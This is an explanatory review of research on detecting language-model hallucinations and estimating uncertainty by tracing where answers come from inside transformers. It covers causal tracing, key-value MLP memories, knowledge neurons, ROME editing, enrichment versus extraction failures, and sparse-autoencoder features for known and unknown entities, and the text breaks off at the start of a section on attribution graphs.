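# Detecting hallucination and estimating uncertainty from where a language model gets its answer

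## What hallucination is and which parts of a model are inspected

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It nearly always gives a fluent answer to a factual question, even when it has no basis for one. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that a document in the prompt does not support. Because hallucinations read like correct answers, researchers look for other ways to detect them. Some compare several answers to the same question. Others inspect the model's internal computation to trace whether an answer comes from facts that training stored in the weights (parametric knowledge), from a document in the prompt, or from neither. If a model normally recalls a fact by moving information from the name in the question to the position where the answer begins, a weak flow of that information might indicate a hallucination.

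### Two errors under one name

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage in a summary that the original document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean "false about the world" later, with models that answer questions without a document. The paper gives an example where these definitions conflict. A prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would count that reply as a hallucination, but a question-answering researcher would not.

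Surveys now usually call a claim that is false about the world a *factuality* hallucination and a departure from the supplied text a *faithfulness* hallucination. Naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is a factuality error, because Jon Fosse won. Writing that a company exceeded analysts' expectations, when the article being summarised says it missed them, is a faithfulness error. In a milder kind of faithfulness error, the model adds something the document neither states nor denies. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference text. The date may well be right even though the text doesn't support it, and an answer can also be perfectly faithful to a document that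 is wrong.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by stating the standard explicitly. The evaluator chooses a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict, then splits the output into single claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. An unverifiable addition is marked "unknown" and so doesn't count as a hallucination, although summarisation researchers would count it as an error. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore measure different things.

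Most authors call a contradiction of the document "intrinsic" and an unverifiable addition "extrinsic", but *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for a failure to recall what the training data should have taught. It also objects that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the test applied to it. That objection seems right, and it matters for anyone inferring errors from sources.

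### What an uncertainty estimate measures

An uncertainty estimate is a number assigned to an answer, and it is higher when there is more reason to doubt the answer. We can use it to detect hallucinations by choosing a threshold and treating every answer with a higher score as suspect.

The trouble is that the number can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast two medical questions. Which hormone does a patient with type 1 diabetes lack? Only insulin will do, and a model that wavers does not know. Which medication should a patient take for type 2 diabetes? Metformin, sulfonylureas and others are all acceptable, so a well-informed model may give different answers on different tries. Uncertainty from missing knowledge goes by the name *epistemic*, and uncertainty from several acceptable answers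 by the name *aleatoric*. Tomov and colleagues write the total as a sum:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's distribution. The left side, the cross-entropy, is the total uncertainty. H(p\*), the entropy of the true distribution, measures how spread out the acceptable answers are, and more knowledge doesn't reduce it. KL(p\* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p\*, and is zero when they match.

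Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over three answers. If all three are equally good, the divergence between the correct distribution p\* and the model's is zero, and the model isn't missing any knowledge. If only one is right, the divergence is log 3, about 1.1, and the model is guessing. The model's output distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that takes only that distribution as input can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. Their measurements are less secure than the proof because they estimate p\* from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's keywords, which only approximates the correct distribution.

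A question can also be unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates this case from the other two with 539 matched triplets of questions: one version with a single answer, one that accepts any of several, and one without the context needed to answer it. Averaged over five models, all 16 methods ranked answers best on the single-answer version. Having several valid answers pushed uncertainty scores up, because each of N equally good answers gets a probability of only 1/N. Unclear questions pushed the scores down, because the models settled on one reading and answered it consistently, which made their answers look safer than ordinary mistakes. The three cases also call for different responses (looking the fact up, doing nothing and asking the user, respectively), and a single uncertainty score can't show which one is needed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026)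 finds even the epistemic–aleatoric split too crude for language models and divides uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the parameters, the next-token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens from them.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays", which a competent model continues with "basketball". LeBron James is usually called the *subject*, playing a sport professionally the *relation*, and basketball the *object*. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token, so the prompt has four positions.

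The model first looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through L layers (48 in the larger GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J, two older models that much of this research uses). Each layer adds two things to each vector:

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

The vector at position i after layer ℓ is xᵢ(ℓ), and xᵢ(0) is the vector from the lookup table. aᵢ(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention part, and mᵢ(ℓ) is the output of its MLP part (multi-layer perceptron; some papers write FFN). The running sum at each position is the *residual stream*. Because it is a sum, researchers can measure or delete a single term and leave the rest in place, which makes this whole line of research practical.

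The MLP works on one position at a time. Anything that travels from "James" to "plays" therefore has to go through attention, which consists of many units called heads. What head h in layer ℓ carries from position j to position i is

aᵢⱼ(ℓ,h) = Aᵢⱼ(ℓ,h) · xⱼ(ℓ−1) · W_V(ℓ,h) · W_O(ℓ,h)

Here xⱼ(ℓ−1) is the vector at the sending position after the previous layer. The value matrix W_V reduces that vector from d numbers to d_h numbers, and the output matrix W_O expands the result back to d numbers to fit the residual stream. Training fixes both matrices. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. To compute it, the head multiplies xᵢ by a query matrix W_Q and xⱼ by a key matrix W_K, takes the dot product of the results and divides by the square root of d_h. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and a softmax turns their scores into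 positive weights that add up to 1. Summing aᵢⱼ over all heads and all sending positions gives the attention term aᵢ(ℓ) in the first formula.

The second formula shows why "how much the model attends to the subject" is ambiguous. A head may put a weight of 0.8 on a token but add almost nothing from it to the output, because the token's value vector is close to zero. This happens routinely with attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the prompt) that receive large weights but hold little content. Some researchers measure the weight A and others the length of the vector a. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use both, and when a name has several tokens, they take the maximum over those tokens.

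In the common account of the example prompt, MLP layers add facts about the player, including his sport, at the subject's tokens, and attention heads then carry the sport to the last position. A final matrix turns the vector x(L) at that position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "basketball" gets the highest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that researchers built this account mostly on prompts that models complete correctly.

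### Ways to read and disturb the vectors

The *logit lens* applies that final matrix to a vector from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this for the subject "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 and got Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. For Sukarno, the Indonesian president, they got Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok, so the list contains associations as well as facts.

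A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, using labeled examples, to predict something about the answer, here whether it is correct. A probe's success shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions for each vector. Researchers call these directions *features* and name them after the texts that activate them most strongly. The rebuilt vector is never exact, and the names are guesses, though often good ones.

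The remaining tools change the model's computation. *Ablation* removes a component's output. For example, Geva and colleagues set the MLP term m to zero at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers, then used the logit lens to count the subject-related tokens that remained there.

*Knockout* cuts the link between two positions without directly editing the vector at either one. The experimenter sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. If the probability of the right answer then drops sharply, the answer depended on information passing along that link in the layers where it was cut.

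*Patching* copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the city of the Space Needle. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding random noise to the subject's tokens lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies vectors from the original run into one place in the noisy run, and the rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much of the fact those vectors hold.

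### Scoring a detector

Most papers report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. For example, if three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four true ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of a false and a true answer. The false answer at 0.9 outranks all four true ones, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1.

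AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk, which is a question of calibration.

### What the output alone reveals, and what it hides

Any method that looks inside a model has to compete with methods that do not. The one that needs the least computation takes the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer and treats a low value as a warning. Agreement methods draw several answers to the same question and measure how similar they are. One of these, *semantic entropy*, groups answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and computes how evenly the probability spreads over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.790 over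 30 combinations of task and model, using ten samples per question, against 0.691 for entropy without the grouping.

All of these methods measure how certain the model is of its answer. If it gives the same false answer ten times with high probability, they all rate the answer as safe, and Farquhar and colleagues say that theirs does not help with systematic errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues measured how common such errors are when the model knows the right answer. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became false, and between 10% and 40% of those were still above the certainty threshold that best separated true answers from false ones. They chose preambles that tend to induce mistakes, so these rates should not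 be expected in ordinary use, but the results show that such errors exist and that sampling more answers would not expose them.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from this that mainstream uncertainty methods are a form of clustering and cannot detect whether an answer is true. That conclusion is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.790 would be impossible if agreement carried no information about truth. Tomov and colleagues also prove that low entropy makes a large error unlikely when a question has a single answer and the model is usually right. The argument does support the narrower claim that agreement is evidence of truth only as far as the model is generally reliable on that kind of question. Chen and colleagues exempt probes from their criticism because correctness labels tie a probe to something outside the model.

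Inspecting a model's internal states does not necessarily improve detection, though. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe on the model's final hidden state averaged only 0.687, and it did worse on questions unlike its training data. Tomov and colleagues found that on questions with several valid answers, simple linear probes fell to between 0.56 and 0.65 (apparently AUROC), hardly better than semantic entropy at 0.52 to 0.67.

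### Three meanings of localisation

Researchers who "localise" knowledge may be after any of three things.

Where a model recalls a fact is poor evidence of where it stores the fact. A fact is stored in the weights that would have to change for the model to give a different answer. It is recalled at the layers and positions where it shows up in the vectors during a run, and it moves along particular links between them. Hase and colleagues tested whether the location of recall predicts the location of storage. They used patching to find the layers at which 652 facts appeared in GPT-J, then edited the MLP weights at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits in the early-to-middle layers succeeded even for facts that patching had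 placed elsewhere. This is less of a problem for hallucination detection, which requires identifying whether recall took place but not changing any weights.

The third meaning is which source supplied the answer, memory or the document. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) separates this from whether the document supports the answer. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the accompanying document states this or is about something else, so even when the document supports the answer, the answer may have come from memory. Asking the model which source it used doesn't settle the question, because it might produce its report by rereading the document or checking the answer against its memory, without any record of how the answer arose.

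Experimenters have often tested whether an answer came from a document or from the model's memory by supplying a document that contradicts the memory, so that the answer shows which source the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such tests conflate where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict between sources. When the document and the memory agree, the wording of the answer doesn't show which one it came from.

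## How a model recalls a stored fact and where recall fails

Researchers need to know what successful recall looks like inside a model before they can tell from its internal activity that an answer came from memory. They did most of this groundwork from 2020 to 2023, using fairly small models that complete short factual sentences. In 2024 researchers began using it to explain false answers.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

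MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described the MLP's computation as a kind of lookup. An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple function f between them, which in their model replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out constants, the layer's output for an input vector x is

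MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Each *key* kᵢ comes from the first matrix and each *value* vᵢ from the second. (They are unrelated to the keys and values of attention.) When x resembles kᵢ, the dot product x·kᵢ is large and the layer adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream. The multiplier, f(x·kᵢ), is the activation of neuron i.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

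The values were harder to interpret. A value's top-scoring token matched the next word of its key's strongest passage at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance, and only in the upper layers. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in it. The experiment therefore supports the view that MLP layers detect patterns and combine many small pushes towards likely words, but it doesn't show that each fact has its own entry. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later supported the claim that people can interpret these units.

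### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that the expression of a fact depends on a handful of neurons. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and reads the text on both sides of them. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored a neuron by raising its activation from zero to its usual value w̄ and adding up the changes in P, the probability of the right answer:

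score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

The right-hand side follows from the left by basic calculus, so the score is the probability lost by switching the neuron off. Dai and colleagues then kept the neurons that scored high across several wordings of the same fact, to filter out those that respond to a particular wording rather than to the fact.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

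Two of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five neurons, so the figure of about four per fact partly reflects that choice. The 29% fall was also expected, since the score selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. Better evidence comes from web texts that played no part in the selection. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the (masked) answer, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject.

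### Causal tracing

BERT fills in blanks, whereas today's chatbots write from left to right. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for recall in a model of the second kind, the larger GPT-2. Their method, *causal tracing*, is the patching procedure from the Space Needle example, organised into three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model completes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every vector.
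2. In the *corrupted run*, noise on the subject's tokens lowers the probability of the right answer.
3. In the *restored run*, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one vector with its saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of the right answer. The indirect effect of a single vector is P(restored) − P(corrupted). Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which vectors matter most.

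Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found a late site at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

The early site depends mainly on MLP layers. Restoring only MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs alone. Meng and colleagues also restored a vector while holding the subject's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that the low-layer vectors identify the subject and the middle MLP layers then add the fact.

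Meng and colleagues tested this reading by editing weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. The key k\* is the average activation pattern for the subject's last token, and an optimiser finds a value v\* that makes the model give a new answer. The edit then changes W so that it returns v\* for k\*, disturbing other entries as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts, and conjectured that any of those layers could store any fact.

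### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing finds vectors that contain what the answer needs, but it leaves open how the information gets from the subject to the answer. Geva and colleagues addressed this in 2023, in the paper that supplied the "Iron Man" example. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. One was "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Their account has three steps:

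1. In the early layers, MLP outputs add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token. This is *enrichment*.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to pick out the fitting fact from the subject's vector and copy it over. This is *extraction*.

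The first step retrieves more facts than the question needs because the model can't yet select the relevant one. When it processes "Music", it has no access to the later words "is owned by".

Geva and colleagues found evidence for each step by blocking or replacing part of the computation. The figures for MLP and attention outputs come from GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of the subject vector's 50 top-scoring tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

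| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Block attention from the last position to the subject, in middle and upper layers | Probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |
| Block attention from the last position to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers | Probability of the answer falls by 35–45% |
| Delete MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in ten early layers | Attributes rate falls by about 88% |
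| Delete attention outputs at the same place | Attributes rate falls by less than 30% |
| Feed later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers | Extraction rate falls by up to 50% |

The first two rows show that the relation's information arrives before the subject's. The next two indicate that the enrichment comes from MLP layers, and the last shows that extraction depends on enrichment.

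The *extraction rate* in the last row is the share of prompts where some layer's attention output, read with the logit lens at the last position, has the answer as its top token. In GPT-2 it was 68.2%, and blocking attention to the subject cut it to 30.2%. The attention heads do more than copy the most prominent fact from the subject's vector, where the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens. After extraction, it ranked first. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions, a head's weights linked the subject's name to the answer, so attention layers appear to store some facts too.

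This account covers roughly 70% of GPT-2's correct answers. MLP layers extracted the answer in some of the others. Blocking is also imperfect, because information can still reach the last position indirectly, through unblocked layers or words.

### Two points of failure

If recall has an enrichment step and an extraction step, it could fail at either one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel, a collection of facts in several wordings. They kept only relations with a single right answer. Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) answered 50% of the prompts correctly, Pythia (6.9 billion) 25%, and GPT-J (6 billion) 27%.

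Yu and colleagues sorted the false answers by applying the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in every layer and noting the best rank the true answer reached. If it never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, they called the error an *enrichment hallucination*, because the MLP layers had supplied too little information about the subject. If it did reach the top 1%, they called it an *extraction hallucination*, because the right answer was available and the model still output a different one.

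| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment hallucinations | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction hallucinations | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The dividing line is lenient. If a token's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in about 27% of cases. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but the model may well have had no useful knowledge of the subject in some of the "extraction" errors, so the percentages are rough.

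Patching experiments separately support this split. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject, kept the noise that made the model prefer the true answer, and swapped individual outputs between the false run and the truthful one. The outputs with the largest effect came from lower MLP layers at the subject for enrichment hallucinations, and from upper attention layers at the last position for extraction hallucinations. Fine-tuning aimed at both places raised accuracy to 47.6% on reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had failed, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

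Yu and colleagues also compared the two types on properties measured outside these layers, averaged over the three models:

| | Enrichment | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with false answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness of the false answer to noise | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the next token) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

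Association strength is the dot product of the input vectors of the subject and the answer. It is higher in extraction hallucinations than in enrichment hallucinations for both the true and the false answer, and the false answer has the stronger association of the two. Extraction hallucinations occur when a subject has strong links, one of which is to an answer that is wrong for the question. Enrichment hallucinations tend to concern obscure subjects.

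Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true answer. For extraction hallucinations, noise reversed the preference in more than half of the trials, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the model was only one step away from the right answer. A simpler explanation is that strong noise removes most of the information about the subject, so a model choosing between two answers might pick either about half the time.

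Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they produce enrichment hallucinations, but the entropies they report are slightly lower for that type, which means more certainty. Either the text or the table is wrong, and the difference in entropy is small in any case, so it would be unwise to build a detector that relies on entropy to separate the two types.

### Missing facts and inaccessible facts

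GPT-J, the oldest of the three models, had by far the largest share of enrichment hallucinations. In much stronger models, few facts seem to be missing altogether. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' answers. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in the article, and as *known* if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions were reversed, asking for the subject instead of the object.

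GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to encode little-known facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The standard for "known" is strict, since a model must pass all four questions to meet it. Even so, a false answer from one of these leading models is weak evidence that the fact is absent from its weights.

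These recall failures aren't necessarily extraction hallucinations. A model may be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. But when asked which band played its first gig at that club, it first has to enrich the club's name with "Oasis", and it may fail at that step. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure, and Yu and colleagues might well classify it as an enrichment hallucination.

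### Objections from editing

The successful ROME edits by Meng and colleagues are weak evidence that causal tracing finds where facts are stored, because Hase and colleagues found that such edits work at almost every layer they tested. On GPT-J, ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. They also found that tracing hardly helps to predict which layer to edit. At layer 6, edits were even slightly *less* successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13).

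Inserting a false fact may be the wrong test, so Hase and colleagues also tried other edits, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model produce it from a noisy subject. The last of these closely resembles causal tracing. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so, which is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured.

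Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the word "knowledge" in "knowledge neuron". They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar and found that in BERT one neuron responds to singular determiners ("this", "that") and another to plural ones ("these", "those"). So the method finds neurons for grammatical agreement as readily as for facts about capital cities. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable. The word isn't plural but often precedes a plural word, which suggests that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence. The neurons had limited influence, since suppressing them changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural.

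Edits made with ROME failed Niu and colleagues' tests of consistency. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 still completed a sentence about Rome with "the capital of Italy". After an edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that the knowledge-neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification.

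They are right about the strong form of the thesis. But a key-value memory keyed by the subject's name would produce the same failed edits, because "Rome" and "Canada" are different keys. The tests show that the stored items are narrower than what we ordinarily call knowing a fact, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that MLP layers add subject-related information during recall. Their causal traces challenge the recall account more directly, because the clean division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared in the traces for grammar and in many of the traces for facts.

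### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly keeps the idea of enrichment at the subject followed by extraction at the last position, but finds both steps less clear-cut. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the early and late sites in every language model it tested. It also examined LLaVA-style models, which feed image vectors into an existing language model to answer questions about images. In these models, the early site was inactive when the subject came as a picture, although the underlying language model used that site for written names. Copying the language model's early MLP outputs into the image model corrected some of its wrong answers. This is good evidence that early enrichment matters, because the same weights recall facts less well without it.

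The roles of MLP and attention layers in recall vary more between models than the early papers implied. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and most LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, and deleting them sharply reduced the subject-related tokens.

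Choe and colleagues' results don't establish their inference that Qwen models store many facts in attention layers. When they held the attention outputs of the most important layer at their corrupted values, the effect in a small Qwen model fell by only 8%, compared with 84% for MLP outputs. They attribute the 8% figure to information taking other routes. But early attention also gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, so deleting early attention might stop the MLP layers from recognising the subject.

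Enrichment is scattered over layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers must process a name for the model to answer correctly. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". They first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name needed no more processing, which was layer 9 for this prompt. Then they skipped some layers when processing the name, filling the gaps with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Jumping straight to layer 5 failed, but jumping to layer 4 worked, and so did then jumping from layer 4 to layer 8.

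In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts could also be recalled through at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the set the model normally uses. A layer can therefore be necessary on one path without being necessary for recall overall. Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the result of Hase and colleagues. They argue that an edit succeeds if it changes a stage that the subject's vector must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

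Extraction has similar complications. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises newer accounts that build on *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) and describe extraction as several mechanisms whose contributions add up. The order of the steps may also vary. When *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention-blocking experiment on English and non-English prompts, information about the subject and the relation reached the last position over the same layers, 10 to 20. The architecture doesn't require attention to select the fact, either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one transformer in which an MLP layer selects the fact and another in which attention does so without any MLP.

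### Whether a detector needs the storage site

One reply to the editing critiques is that a hallucination detector only needs to read a trace of recall, not find where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues' own view is consistent with this reply, since they hold that causal tracing shows which vectors carry factual information and that editing is a separate question.

The reply works only if recall looks different from guessing inside the model. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) gives some evidence that it does. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. The paper separated such cases and repeated the tracing experiments on each. Exact recall depended on MLP layers in the middle of the model, while guesses and rules of thumb depended on late MLP layers at the last position.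 The difference appeared even among correct answers, so it reflects how the model reached an answer and not just whether the answer was true.

The redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found is less of a problem for detection than for editing, because a detector reads an undisturbed run, in which the model normally uses the shorter path. But the layers involved still differ from fact to fact, and the balance between MLP and attention differs between model families, so a detector tuned to one layer of one model may not work on another.

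The bigger difficulty is that a model can retrieve a lot about a subject, which gives it a rich subject vector, and still answer wrongly. Yu and colleagues found that the true answer was among the retrieved material in 78% of Llama-2's errors. A detector that measured only enrichment would miss many of these errors. Attention probes also cover the later step, because they measure the flow of information from the subject to the last position, but a strong flow can carry a wrong association.

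## Features and neurons that mark whether the model knows the subject

If a model already computes a signal for whether it knows the subject, a detector could use that signal instead of following recall step by step. Researchers have found several candidates, some of them sparse autoencoder features and others single neurons. It is less clear whether these signals represent recognising the name, knowing the fact in question, or being willing to answer. A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact, and it can be willing to answer whether or not it knows the fact.

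### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of whether the model knows the subject in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

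They then used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that fires on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. For features that mark unknown names, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. To find a feature that works for all kinds of names, Ferrando and colleagues picked the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

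The best features were in the middle layers, with scores peaking around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter version. One feature fires on the real names "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another fires on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

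These autoencoders came from the *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by further training (fine-tuning), which also teaches it to decline some questions. To see whether the chat model uses the same features, Ferrando and colleagues *steered* it. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the question:

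x ← x + αd

They chose α so that the added vector was about twice as long as a typical vector in those layers. With the direction for unknown names added, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of the 100 questions about unknown names of each type. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the direction for known names lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it led the model to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

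*Do I Know This Entity?* also links these features to the extraction step of recall. Two attention heads in layers 18 and 20, which copy facts about all four kinds of subject to the last position, attend more to a name when the model knows it. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The signal seems to affect both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves about the subject. That would help explain why information sometimes flows weakly from the subject to the answer.

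### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such features lead the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or refuse. They approximated the model's MLP layers with features and drew *attribution graphs*, which show how strongly active features raise or lower one another's activation on a single prompt.

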